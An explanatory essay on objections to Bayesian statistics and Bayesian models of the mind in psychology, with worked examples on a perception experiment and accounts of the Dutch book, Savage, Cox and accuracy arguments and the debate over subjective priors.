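# Objections to Bayesian statistics in psychology and cognitive science, and the replies

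## What Bayesian inference is and how psychology uses it

Bayesian inference is a way of using probability to learn from evidence. Someone starts with a probability for each possible answer to a question, observes some data, and revises the probabilities with a formula called Bayes' rule. The rule is named after Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman whose essay on the problem was published by Richard Price in 1763, after Bayes's death. According to *Bayesian statistics and modelling* (van de Schoot, Depaoli and colleagues, 2021), Pierre-Simon Laplace published the rule itself, and it became prominent in applied statistics only in the last fifty years.

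Some psychologists use Bayes' rule to analyse the results of their experiments, either instead of significance tests or alongside them. Others treat it as a theory of what the mind does when it perceives, learns and reasons. Both uses have drawn objections for decades, and some of the sharpest critics are Bayesians themselves. Critics have objected that the starting probabilities are a matter of taste, that the method does not show when the whole model is wrong, and that people do not think this way. Defenders have replied to each objection.

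### One hundred trials

Suppose a participant in a vision experiment looks at a faintly shaded disc on each trial and has to say whether it is a bump or a dent. The participant is right on 60 of 100 trials, while guessing would give about 50. The psychologist wants to know θ, the participant's true rate of correct answers, which is the proportion they would get right over an endless run of such trials.

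A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming another is true. In symbols, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), which generally differs from P(B | A). If θ is exactly 0.5, the probability of exactly 60 right answers in 100 is 0.011. This is P(data | θ = 0.5), and it can be calculated with the binomial formula, the same one used for coin tosses. The psychologist wants the reverse, P(θ = 0.5 | data), which the binomial formula alone does not give.

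Bayes' rule does. "A and B" is the same event as "B and A", so P(A | B) × P(B) equals P(B | A) × P(A), and a division gives

P(θ | data) = P(data | θ) × P(θ) / P(data)

P(θ) is the prior, the probability of a value of θ before the current data come in. P(data | θ) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under each value of θ. P(data) is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data under the whole model, averaged over the prior. The left-hand side is the posterior. A drawback of the rule is that someone must supply the prior.

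The simplest case allows only two rates, 0.5 (guessing) and 0.6, each with a prior probability of one half. The likelihoods are 0.011 and 0.081, and the marginal likelihood is their average, 0.046. The posterior probability of 0.6 is then 0.5 × 0.081 / 0.046, or about 0.88, and the posterior probability of guessing is 0.12. This is more than ten times the probability of the data under guessing (0.011), and of these two probabilities, only the posterior depends on the prior.

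Since more than two rates are possible, a more natural prior is the uniform, or flat, prior, which spreads probability evenly over every θ from 0 to 1. Any single value on a continuum has probability zero, so the analyst works with a density, a curve whose area over a range is the probability of that range. The uniform prior's density is a horizontal line at height 1. Under this prior, all 101 scores from 0 to 100 are equally probable before the data are seen, so the marginal likelihood of 60 right is 1/101, about 0.0099.

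The step from prior to posterior is essentially a comparison of predictions, and *The JASP guidelines for conducting and reporting a Bayesian analysis* (JASP is a free statistics program) present it this way. A value of θ becomes more plausible if it predicted the data better than the average over all values, and less plausible if it predicted them worse.

| True rate θ | Probability of exactly 60 right | Ratio to the average, 0.0099 |
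|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.00002 | 0.002 |
| 0.50 | 0.011 | 1.1 |
| 0.55 | 0.049 | 4.9 |
| 0.60 | 0.081 | 8.2 |
| 0.65 | 0.047 | 4.8 |
| 0.70 | 0.008 | 0.9 |

Multiplying the prior by the last column gives the height of the posterior at each rate. The curve is proportional to θ⁶⁰(1 − θ)⁴⁰, which belongs to the beta family. Statisticians write the uniform prior as Beta(1, 1), add the 60 successes to the first number and the 40 failures to the second, and get Beta(61, 41).

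We can read the remaining results from this curve. Its mean is 61/102, about 0.60. The middle 95% of its area runs from about 0.50 to 0.69. This range is a 95% credible interval, which means that θ lies inside it with probability 0.95, given this prior and model. About 98% of the area lies above 0.5.

Suppose the same participant had done 100 trials the day before and got 50 right. The posterior from that day, Beta(51, 51), becomes the prior for the next day's data. The new posterior is Beta(111, 91), with a mean of 0.55, and the probability that the true rate exceeds one half falls to about 0.92. Van de Schoot and colleagues describe the posterior as a compromise between prior knowledge and observed evidence.

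The 0.98 is not the probability that the participant is doing something other than guessing, because the uniform prior gave exact guessing (θ = 0.5) a probability of zero, and no data can change that. The table even shows the density at 0.5 rising slightly, from 1 to 1.1, although nearly all of the posterior lies above that point. A psychologist who wants to compare exact chance with all other values of θ has to give θ = 0.5 its own nonzero prior probability and compute a Bayes factor, the ratio of the two models' marginal likelihoods. A separate dispute over Bayes factors began in 2007.

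The 0.98 also doesn't show that the model is right. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the rate is constant. If the participant guessed for the first fifty trials and then learned the task, Beta(61, 41) is a precise description of a constant rate that never existed. The psychologist John Kruschke (2013) writes in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian* that the posterior shows only which of the available parameter values are "less bad" than the others. The analyst has to check separately whether even the least bad of them fits the data.

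### The p-value of the same data

A conventional analysis would use a significance test. The test starts from a null hypothesis, here that θ is exactly 0.5, and yields a p-value, which is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as far from expectation as the one observed. For 60 right out of 100, this is the probability of getting 60 or more right, or 40 or fewer, which is about 0.057. Because this is above the usual threshold of 0.05, the result is not significant, and a psychologist following this convention would not claim that the participant beats chance.

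The p-value of 0.057 is the probability of getting a score at least as extreme as the one observed if the participant was guessing. It therefore counts scores that nobody observed, such as 61 or 38. It is not the probability that the participant was guessing, and 0.943 is not the probability that the participant was doing better or worse than guessing. Calculating a p-value requires no prior, which is much of its appeal to people who distrust priors. But because it leaves out the prior, it can't be converted into the probability of a hypothesis unless one is added.

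Despite this contrast, the two calculations give similar numbers. The probability of 60 or more under guessing, which is half the p-value, is 0.028, and the posterior probability that θ is below 0.5 is 0.023. Flat priors often produce such close agreement with samples of this size. But the posterior probability depends on the prior. It rises to about 0.08 for the participant with the mediocre first day, while the p-value for these 100 trials stays the same. The credible interval just excludes 0.5 and the p-value just misses significance, but this difference matters little, because the common normal approximation to the same test gives a p-value of 0.046, which is significant.

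The p-value and the confidence interval belong to frequentist statistics, which judges a method by how often it would err over repeated use. A 95% confidence interval for these data has almost the same endpoints as the credible interval, but its 95% describes the procedure. Over many experiments, about 95 in 100 intervals computed this way would contain the true rate. In a 2008 *Rejoinder*, the statistician Andrew Gelman wrote that Bayesian statistics is about making probability statements and frequentist statistics is about evaluating them. On that account the two are not strictly rivals, and a single analysis can be both. A Bayesian can compute Beta(61, 41) and then ask how often credible intervals computed this way would contain the true rate.

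### Two uses of one rule

In everything so far the psychologist held the prior. In the other use of Bayes, the participant does.

People usually see a disc that is lighter at the top as a bump and one that is lighter at the bottom as a dent. According to the standard explanation, which Kruschke gives, perception applies prior knowledge that light comes from above, from the sun and sky. A disc with a light top could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. Suppose that bumps and dents are equally common, and that the visual system gives light from above a probability of 0.9. The bump lit from above then has a prior probability of 0.45, and the dent lit from below has 0.05. Both would produce the same image, so the posterior probability of a bump is 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. An account like this, which explains behaviour as exact or approximate Bayesian inference, is called a Bayesian model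 of cognition.

In *Bayesian models of mind, psychometric models, and data analytic models*, Kruschke (2011) distinguishes three uses of Bayesian inference by what the parameters refer to. In general data analysis, they describe a pattern in the data. For example, a regression line can show that ice cream sales fall as sleeves get longer, but its slope need not correspond to anything in the process that sells ice cream. In a psychometric model, the parameters describe the person who produced the data, such as the positions of objects on a mental map that a researcher reconstructs from similarity ratings. In both of these uses, the researcher infers the parameters. In a model of the mind, the parameters stand for things in the world, such as the shape of a surface or the angle of the light, and the mind infers them.

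The experiment with the discs could involve both uses, or either one without the other. One psychologist might test the light-from-above model using only p-values. Another might use posterior distributions to show that participants ignore where light usually comes from.

An objection to Bayesian data analysis need not apply to Bayesian models of the mind, and vice versa. For example, the complaint that priors are subjective means, in data analysis, that a scientist's opinions should not influence the report of an experiment. That complaint does not apply to a theory of vision, because the perceiver's prior is supposed to be a fact about the perceiver, which experiments can support or refute. Critics of Bayesian models of cognition worry instead that theorists can pick whichever prior makes the behaviour come out as optimal. Conversely, if people neglect how common a disease is when they interpret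 a medical test, that counts against a Bayesian account of their judgment. It does not affect the posterior Beta(61, 41), because a calculation can be correct even if people are bad at doing it themselves.

Kruschke writes that it is appropriate to analyse scientific data with Bayesian methods even if human perception and cognition prove impossible to model adequately as Bayesian inference. He had made the same case in *What to believe* (2010), where he observed that Bayesian models of the mind had attracted great interest while Bayesian data analysis had not. He calls himself agnostic about Bayesian models of the mind and says he "wouldn't be heartbroken" if nobody could build ones that accurately capture human behaviour.

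Bayesian statistics and Bayesian theories of the mind are rightly treated as separate, but they are not fully independent. One family of arguments, dating back to 1926, holds that rational degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. If these arguments succeed, they support both statisticians who use Bayesian methods and theorists who expect minds to be rational. If they fail, both groups lose that support and would have to defend their methods by their results.

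Bayesian models of the mind came to take up a large share of the journals that specialise in psychological theory, as Hahn (2014) describes in *The Bayesian boom*. Even *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, a review hostile to the Bayesian brain hypothesis, ranks it among the most influential frameworks in current cognitive science and neuroscience.

### Who stands where

Several of the people in these disputes are easy to put on the wrong side.

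Andrew Gelman, a Bayesian at Columbia University, wrote *Objections to Bayesian statistics* (2008) in the voice of a hypothetical anti-Bayesian. In the *Rejoinder*, he answered the objections one by one and judged most of them resolved. He does, however, reject much of Bayesian philosophy and criticize some Bayesian practice. Tutorials such as *Navigating the Bayes maze* teach psychologists that probability measures the strength of a belief. In *Bayesian inference is not what you think it is!*, Gelman instead describes his own use of Bayes as souped-up least squares, a way to get better estimates within a model. When he and two colleagues studied police stops in New York, they estimated the rates at which officers stopped different ethnic groups, rather than the probability that those rates were equal.

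Andrew Gelman recommended Bayesian methods to psychologists on practical grounds, such as the use of prior information and more stable estimates, in a post for the Psychonomic Society, *The four horsemen of #BayesInPsych*. He declined to recommend them for their coherence, the agreement of a person's probabilities with the laws of probability. He and Yuling Yao later published a list of the method's failings, *Holes in Bayesian Statistics* (2020). They explain that they chose to criticize Bayesian inference because they use it for much of their applied work.

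Two people named Cox appear in this debate. David R. Cox (1924–2022) was a British statistician who worked mainly in the frequentist tradition and criticised the idea that personal belief belongs in the analysis of scientific data. Richard T. Cox (1898–1991) was an American physicist. In 1946 he published a theorem stating that, under certain assumptions, anyone who reasons consistently with degrees of plausibility must follow the rules of probability, and defenders of Bayesian inference have relied on it since. The two camps do borrow from each other. For example, Gelman and the statistician Cosma Shalizi described their procedure for checking a Bayesian model as the "pure significance testing" of David Cox and his co-author David Hinkley, in a passage that Kruschke quotes.

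Ulrike Hahn, a psychologist at Birkbeck, University of London, defends Bayesian models of cognition in an article whose subtitle asks whether the Bayesian boom is a good thing or a bad one. The opening pages describe the critics' charges at length. Hahn argues that Matt Jones and Bradley Love, Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis, and Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans criticize a whole framework when their complaints apply, at best, to some of the models built in it.

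## The arguments that belief should obey probability, from 1926

Bayes' rule is mathematically sound because it follows from the definition of conditional probability. But the claim that a person's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability needs a defence. Under these laws, no degree of belief can be below zero, and something certain to be true gets 1. If two things cannot both happen, the degree of belief that one or the other will happen must equal the sum of the degrees of belief in each. Philosophers call the view that rational beliefs obey these laws probabilism, and its defenders have argued for it from bets, preferences, the logic of plausibility and accuracy.

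### Bets that lose whatever happens

The British philosopher Frank Ramsey gave the first of these arguments in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned the central point only in passing, and people have argued since about what he meant. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the idea in 1937 by identifying a person's degree of belief with a betting price.

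The first premise is that a person's degree of belief in a claim sets the price they should consider fair for a bet on it. In the philosopher Alan Hajek's example of a coin toss, someone who believes to degree 0.5 that the coin will land heads should be equally willing to buy or sell, for 50 cents, a bet that pays $1 if it does. The second premise is a theorem. If someone's prices break the laws of probability, there is a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that are each acceptable at those prices but together guarantee that person a loss. The third premise is that being open to a Dutch book is a fault in a person's beliefs. It follows that beliefs should obey the laws of probability.

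Suppose an agent believes "A and B" to degree 0.40 but B alone only to degree 0.30. The agent buys a $1 bet on "A and B" for $0.40 and sells a $1 bet on B for $0.30, so the agent is $0.10 down before either bet is settled.

| What turns out true | Agent collects | Agent pays out | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | $1 | $1 | −$0.10 |
| B but not A | $0 | $1 | −$1.10 |
| Not B | $0 | $0 | −$0.10 |

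The agent doesn't gain in any row of the table. The agent has made what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Hahn counts it as a logical error because "A and B" can't be true unless B is true, as the table shows.

Other violations also expose an agent to a sure loss. An agent who prices a certain truth at $0.90 will sell a bet on it for that much and then have to pay out $1. An agent who prices a home win in a football match at $0.30, a draw at $0.30, and "a home win or a draw" at $0.50 will buy the first two bets and sell the third, losing $0.10 whatever the result. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the agent's prices obey the laws. The argument depends on this result, since there would be little point in obeying the laws if agents who did so were just as exposed to sure losses.

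### Refusing to bet, and disliking risk

One objection to the Dutch book argument is that the agent can decline the bets. Most people never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them, and a bookmaker who mistakenly took the other side of every bet could give them a sure gain. Hahn answers that people can avoid a particular Dutch book this way but can't avoid all bets, since daily life forces them to make decisions under uncertainty. That is true, but no one arranges those decisions to guarantee a loss.

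A better answer is that the loss is only a symptom of a mistake in how the agent values the tickets. In the example, the agent values a ticket on "A and B" more highly than a ticket on B, although the first never pays unless the second does too. This is a mistake even if nobody ever sells a ticket. Ramsey wrote that the choices of someone with such beliefs would depend on the form in which the options were offered, which he called absurd. On this reading the argument doesn't require actual bets, but it still assumes a link between belief and price, and several objections to that link remain.

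One objection is that the argument for the law about sums assumes that bets acceptable individually are also acceptable together. They need not be, since someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but not both. Another objection is that the laws require full belief in every logical truth, including those nobody has proved yet, but a student who gives an unfamiliar theorem a probability of one half seems sensible. The philosopher Brian Hedden has also pointed out that someone willing to take either side of a bet at one price must already have degrees of belief in a claim and its denial that add up to 1, so the first premise contains part of the conclusion.

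The objection that has mattered most in psychology is based on risk aversion. Many people would take $10 for certain over an even chance of $30 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $15 on average. Emmanuel Pothos and Jerome Busemeyer, who model human judgment with quantum probability, argue that people must maximise money to avoid Dutch books. They argue that people who maximise subjective value instead can accept a Dutch book while obeying the classical laws of probability.

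Hahn replies that this conflates subjective value with risk aversion. Subjective value is no obstacle, because the bets can pay in units of whatever the agent values. Risk aversion costs money by definition, since a risk-averse person gives up some average gain for certainty. If that person is open to a Dutch book, this is a further disadvantage of the preference. It may be worth accepting, but that doesn't make the sure loss good. The reply seems right about what risk aversion costs. But paying the bets in subjective value brings back the problem with packages, because it requires assuming that the values of separate bets add up.

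### Changing beliefs over time

The arguments so far concern beliefs at a single moment. Bayesian inference also includes a rule for changing beliefs, called conditioning. When a person learns T, their new degree of belief in S should equal their old conditional probability P(S | T). David Lewis found a Dutch book against anyone who plans to update in any other way, and Paul Teller published it in 1973 with credit to Lewis. Brian Skyrms later argued the converse, that conditioning protects against such a book.

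Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, gives a numerical example. An agent assigns T a probability of 0.20 and S a conditional probability of 0.50 given T, but will raise the probability of S to 0.60 if T turns out true. A bookmaker who knows this offers two bets now and a third only if T turns out true.

| Bet | T false | T true, S true | T true, S false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent buys, for $0.02, a bet paying $0.10 if T | −$0.02 | +$0.08 | +$0.08 |
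| Agent sells, for $0.50, a $1 bet on S (void if T is false) | $0 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| After learning T, agent buys a $1 bet on S for $0.60 | no bet | +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
| Total | −$0.02 | −$0.02 | −$0.02 |

The agent has in effect sold S at 50 cents and bought it back at 60. The first bet spreads this loss so that the agent also loses if T is false.

The trick works only if the bookmaker knows the 0.60 in advance. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points out that someone who waits for the evidence and then picks new probabilities, however strangely, isn't open to this Dutch book. The argument applies to people who follow a rule fixed beforehand. J. Dmitri Gallow (2019) adds, in an abstract listed on PhilArchive, that the theorems need substantial assumptions about which evidence a person might receive. So the case for conditioning is weaker than the case for coherence at a moment, but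 it does cover a statistician who commits to an analysis before the data come in.

### Savage's axioms and small worlds

Leonard Savage, an American statistician, started from preferences instead of prices. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), a person chooses between acts, and each act leads to some consequence in each possible state of the world. Savage's axioms require that the person can rank all the acts and that the ranking doesn't run in a circle. Another axiom, the sure-thing principle, requires a person choosing between two acts to ignore any states in which both have the same consequence. Savage illustrated this with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before an election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he should buy without knowing who will win.

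One of the remaining, more technical axioms requires that if a person would rather stake a prize on rain than on snow, changing the prize doesn't reverse the choice. This lets Savage infer beliefs from preferences, because people would rather stake a prize on the event they find more probable. From the full set of axioms, he proved that a person who satisfies them must choose as if they had a single set of probabilities and a measure of value, or utility, and always took the act with the highest expected utility. An extra dollar need not always add the same utility, so an ordinary dislike of risk doesn't violate the axioms.

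The arguments from bets and from preferences share a weakness, though. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, observes that both connect beliefs to preferences, which are not clearly a matter of what it is reasonable to believe. Savage's theorem shows that a person whose preferences satisfy his axioms acts as if they assigned probabilities to events. Someone could accept this and still doubt that beliefs themselves must obey the laws of probability.

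Savage himself limited his theory further, to what he called small worlds, problems narrow enough that a person can set out the states and consequences in advance. Taken to the extreme, the theory would have a person list every policy for the rest of their life and every relevant state of the world, then choose once and for all, which he thought ridiculous. He admitted that he had no sharp rule for identifying small worlds. The experiment with the shaded discs is a good example of one, because the participant's true rate must lie between 0 and 1. But when a scientist chooses among theories of vision, the right theory may be one that nobody has thought of, and Savage's axioms don't determine how much probability to reserve for it.

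### Richard Cox's theorem

Richard T. Cox wanted rules that would hold for any sensible measure of plausibility, without relying on bets or preferences. He published the idea in 1946 and expanded it into a short book, *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (Cox, 1961), which begins with two axioms. The first is that the plausibility of a statement on given evidence determines the plausibility of its denial. The second is that the plausibility of two statements together depends only on the plausibility of the first and the plausibility of the second assuming the first is true.

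Cox illustrates the second axiom with Sir John Maundeville's report that Noah's Ark is still visible on Mount Ararat on a clear day. To believe it, we must think three things probable, each of which adds to the doubt: that Maundeville wrote from memory and not from imagination, that his memory was sound if he did, and that somebody really saw the Ark if both are true.

In symbols, let Bel(V | U) be the plausibility of V given U. The axioms say that there are functions S and F such that

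Bel(not V | U) = S(Bel(V | U))

Bel(V and V′ | U) = F(Bel(V′ | V and U), Bel(V | U))

For ordinary probabilities, S(x) is 1 − x and F(x, y) is x times y. Cox assumed that plausibility is a single number and that S and F are smooth, but he did not assume these formulas. He concluded that any such measure is probability on a different scale, much as one can give the steepness of a staircase in degrees or as a ratio of height to width.

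The proof uses chains of three links, like the one about the Ark. Combining the first two links and then adding the third must give the same answer as combining the last two and then adding the first. In symbols, F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z), a property called associativity. If a smooth function has this property, a change of scale turns it into multiplication. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade described a measure in which a chain is as plausible as its least plausible link. This measure satisfies both axioms but is not a probability on any scale, and only the smoothness requirement excludes it.

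In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern described a gap in the argument about chains. The argument proves the equation only for values of x, y and z that occur together in some chain. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, there are finitely many chains, and the equation can fail for any other values.

Halpern built a world of twelve outcomes in which associativity fails. The values 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 all occur there as plausibilities, but never as three links of one chain. Ordinary multiplication gives 3/19 whichever pair is multiplied first. With Halpern's F, starting with the last two values gives 5/19, and combining 3/5 with that gives (3 − δ)/19, where δ is a tiny positive number. Starting with the first two gives 3/11, and combining that with 11/19 gives exactly 3/19. Both axioms hold and F is smooth, yet no change of scale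 turns this measure into a probability.

In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern sets out several added assumptions that repair the theorem. The mathematician Jeff Paris had already given a rigorous proof in 1994 by assuming that for any three numbers between 0 and 1 there is a chain whose plausibilities come as close to them as we like. This requires infinitely many events. One can supply them by adding an endless series of coin tosses to the problem, or by requiring a single measure of plausibility to work across many finite problems at once. Another repair is to stipulate that F is associative and that S satisfies two similar equations for all numbers, whether or not those numbers ever arise. This makes the theorem hold in the finite case, but Halpern finds it hard to call the last of these equations natural. Paul Snow pointed out that Cox had stipulated associativity in 1946, and Halpern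 withdrew his charge that Cox had overlooked it.

The gap matters because the theorem's best-known advocate, the physicist E. T. Jaynes, insisted on working with finite sets. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015) calls Jaynes's proof incorrect as written and constructs a version that doesn't need infinite domains. In *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, Van Horn (2017) instead derives probability on finite sets by requiring only that a logic of plausibility preserve four properties of ordinary logic.

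The mathematics is therefore reasonably sound, and a sceptic would do better to question the assumption that plausibility is a single number. As Halpern notes, this assumption means that any two claims are comparable. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the beliefs of someone who cannot say whether a drought or a recession is more likely, and doesn't think them equally likely either. Halpern wrote that the counterexample implies "Not much" for the use of probability, since there are many other justifications for it.

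### Accuracy without bets

Hahn regards the argument from accuracy as more direct than the Dutch book. Beliefs are supposed to be accurate, and a scoring rule measures how accurate they are. The best known is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of x, the penalty is (1 − x)² if it rains and x² if it stays dry. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect no other report to score better than what they really believe, and strictly proper if they expect every other report to score worse.

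Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 0.7. The expected penalty for reporting x is

0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x² = (x − 0.7)² + 0.21

which is smallest when x is 0.7. Hedging with a report of 0.5 raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.25, and claiming to be certain raises it to 0.30. Without the squares, honesty stops paying. If the penalty is just the distance from the truth, the honest report has an expected penalty of 0.42 and a false claim of certainty has one of 0.30.

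The main theorem concerns incoherent beliefs, such as believing "A and B" to degree 0.40 but B to degree 0.30. An agent with these beliefs could have given both 0.35 and received a lower total Brier penalty in every case. The penalty would fall from 0.85 to 0.845 if A and B are both true, from 0.65 to 0.545 if only B is true, and from 0.25 to 0.245 if B is false.

| What turns out true | Beliefs 0.40 and 0.30 | Beliefs 0.35 and 0.35 |
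|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 0.850 | 0.845 |
| B but not A | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| Not B | 0.250 | 0.245 |

The coherent beliefs are more accurate in every case, so the agent could have known without any evidence that the original beliefs were not the best available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains that this holds for any continuous, strictly proper measure of accuracy. Every incoherent set of beliefs has a coherent alternative that is more accurate whatever happens, and nothing beats a coherent set in this way. The philosopher James Joyce based an argument for probabilism on this kind of result in 1998.

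Hahn's argument about how beliefs should change relies on Roger Rosenkrantz, who showed that conditioning gives the highest expected score after sampling under any proper scoring rule. Other methods of updating need larger samples, on average, to be as accurate. Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew went further in 2010 and derived both conditioning and the laws of probability from the aim of minimising inaccuracy, measured by the Brier score.

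The weak point is the choice of score. If the penalty were the cube of the error, a forecaster who believes 0.7 would do best to report about 0.60. A defender of the argument therefore has to justify squaring the error rather than cubing it, without assuming that the score should reward probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes several attempts, including Leitgeb and Pettigrew's, which singles out the Brier score. Joyce argued in 2009 that a good score must be strictly proper because every coherent set of beliefs is the uniquely rational response to some possible evidence. That premise is plausible, but a critic of probabilism has little reason to grant it.

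Graham Oddie makes a different objection, that the Brier score ignores how close a wrong answer is to the right one. This matters to anyone who studies how people estimate quantities. The flag of Suriname has one star. Suppose one person is certain that it has two, and another is evenly split between two and three. The first person seems closer to the truth, yet their Brier penalty is 2 and the second person's is only 1.5.

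### Coherent and wrong

Hahn uses these arguments to explain why Bayesian inference is a norm, a standard for how people ought to reason. The arguments don't depend on how people actually reason, so experiments on reasoning can neither refute nor confirm the standard. The standard applies only to the inference, not to the goal a model assumes people have. In a well-known model by the psychologist John Anderson, for example, people sort unlabelled objects into categories to predict features they haven't seen yet. The model uses Bayesian inference, but a person who sorts the objects differently has made no mistake, because sorting can have other purposes.

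Even where the norm applies, coherence only limits how beliefs fit together and doesn't make them true. A person who is 99% sure that the Earth is flat and 1% sure that it isn't is coherent, so no bookmaker can build a Dutch book against them, though one who knows the Earth is round can still win a lot of their money. Conditioning doesn't guarantee a sound conclusion either, because the expected score in Rosenkrantz's result is an average over the person's own prior. Gelman and Yao have since argued that subjective priors are often incoherent.

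The participant was right on 60 of 100 trials. A psychologist with a flat prior concludes that there is a 0.98 probability that the true rate is above one half. A second psychologist strongly expects people to guess on discs this faint and starts from Beta(500, 500), as if 1,000 earlier trials had been split evenly between right and wrong answers. After the same 100 trials, the second psychologist puts the probability at about 0.73. Both have obeyed every law of probability and conditioned correctly on the same data. The arguments of Ramsey, Savage and Cox don't determine which prior was better.

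## Whether priors are too subjective for science, from the 1950s

A reader of the two psychologists' reports wants to know how well people see faint discs, and may wonder why the psychologists' own expectations should affect the answer. Frequentists have objected to personal priors for this reason since the 1950s, when Savage began urging statisticians to use them in ordinary data analysis.

### David Cox's objection

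In July 1959, Savage lectured to a group of statisticians in London. *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962) contains the lecture and the replies. Savage argued that personal probability would, in a sense, make statistics less subjective. People who use standard methods already choose between tests and estimators by judgment, and he thought using personal probability would make those choices more disciplined.

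David Cox, the British statistician, agreed that scientists need judgment, for example in deciding which odd result to follow up. But he thought statistical methods usually address a narrower question, which the standard methods answer in a nearly impersonal way. Suppose a treated group does better than a control group, and the difference is significant at the 0.1% level. Anyone who denies that the treatment works must argue that chance produced an exceptionally misleading result, that the experiment went wrong, or that the analysis was inappropriate. People can discuss the experiment and the analysis rationally. With a personal prior, by contrast, the answer varies between people, and for the same person over time. Cox called this a disagreement about tactics. He wanted personal judgment to come in after the calculation, when people interpret the result.

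Cox put the objection most fully in a comment printed with Dennis Lindley's *The philosophy of statistics* (2000). He was helping to write a report on whether mobile phones damage health. Phones were new and brain tumours take years to develop, so the report had to rely mostly on studies of animals and cells. He could roughly estimate his own probability that such studies apply to people, but he wanted to know what it ought to be. He saw no reason for anyone else to care about his probability unless he could base it on explicit information, such as how often similar laboratory studies had been misleading.

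Cox also complained that the theory treats a probability of one half the same way whether it comes from flimsy information or a massive database. He admired the theory's coherence, but if forced to choose, he would put agreement with the real world ahead of self-consistency.

Lindley, a subjective Bayesian, held that a prior expresses a person's own degrees of belief. He replied that these beliefs are those of the client, the scientist who knows the subject, and that the statistician only helps put them into numbers. Such beliefs always depend on information. Lindley also argued that standard methods leave out much of the uncertainty. For example, a standard error for a forecast of AIDS cases reflects only the variation in the data, but the forecast could also fail because publicity makes people more cautious. Cox answered that the cover of the first British report on AIDS showed this uncertainty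 with several quite different forecasts. He thought combining them into one probability would have hidden the problem.

Lindley's reply works for a single well-informed client. The mobile phone report had many clients, including manufacturers and environmentalists. Lindley conceded that his ideas do not directly apply to opposing groups, and he knew of no general method that does. Psychologists who disagree about an effect are in much the same position, so this part of Cox's objection stands.

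### Stable estimation

Savage had already offered a different reply in London, arguing that with enough good data it hardly matters whose prior the analyst uses. He asked the audience to imagine holding a potato and wondering what it weighs. Few people could write down a complete prior for the weight. But they could say that 146 grams seems about as likely as 147, that their prior changes by at most a few per cent over any 10 grams between 100 and 300, and that it is nowhere enormously higher outside that range, such as 1,000 times higher, than within it.

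They then weigh the potato on a balance whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 gram, and it reads 174.3 grams. The likelihood is almost zero for any weight more than 5 grams from the reading. Within that range the prior is nearly constant, so multiplying by it barely changes the likelihood's shape. The posterior is therefore very close to a normal curve centred on 174.3 grams with a standard deviation of 1 gram, and nobody has to specify the prior in detail to obtain it.

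For example, suppose one person expected about 150 grams and another about 250, both with normal priors and a standard deviation of 50. Their posterior means are 174.29 and 174.33 grams. These priors are steeper than Savage's condition allows, but the posterior means still agree to within a twentieth of a gram.

Savage called this precise measurement. In 1963 he and two psychologists brought the idea to psychology under the name stable estimation, when Edwards, Lindman and Savage published *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research* in the journal *Psychological Review*. Their article introduced many psychologists to Bayesian methods. The argument has two conditions:

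- The prior is nearly constant over the range of values that the data favour.
- The prior is not enormously higher anywhere else.

The experiment with the discs shows what happens when a prior breaks these conditions. Suppose the participant keeps getting 60% of the trials right, and a third psychologist mildly expects the participant to be guessing. This psychologist starts from Beta(10, 10), which is equivalent to having seen 10 right and 10 wrong answers in earlier trials. The table gives each psychologist's posterior mean.

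| Trials so far | Flat prior, Beta(1, 1) | Mild prior, Beta(10, 10) | Strong prior, Beta(500, 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.583 | 0.533 | 0.501 |
| 100 | 0.598 | 0.583 | 0.509 |
| 1,000 | 0.600 | 0.598 | 0.550 |
| 10,000 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.591 |
| 100,000 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.599 |

After 1,000 trials, the 95% credible interval is 0.57 to 0.63 under both the flat and mild priors, but 0.53 to 0.57 under the strong prior. The mild prior is only 1.4 times as high at 0.5 as at 0.6, while the strong prior is about 700 million times as high. More data reduce a prior's influence because the likelihood narrows, and a smooth prior varies less over a narrower range. But overcoming the strong prior would take far more trials than most experiments provide.

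Data cannot correct a prior that rules out the true value. If a psychologist gives zero probability to every rate above 0.55, no number of trials will lead them to a rate of 0.6. Stable estimation also fails for the hypothesis that the rate is exactly 0.5, because the prior then has a spike of probability at a single point. This is one reason Bayes factors became a separate dispute.

Savage knew these limits. Someone who weighed the same potato yesterday and got 170 grams has a sharply peaked prior and should end up near 172, halfway between the two readings. He also acknowledged that some opinions will still be far apart however much data people have. In 1934, the statistician Ronald Fisher had argued that if large samples make the prior irrelevant, it is more natural to conclude that the data support valid conclusions without one. Savage thought Fisher was mistaken. The table supports Savage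 on the strong prior, but a psychologist with 1,000 trials and no strong expectations could reasonably side with Fisher.

### Priors that are meant to carry no opinion

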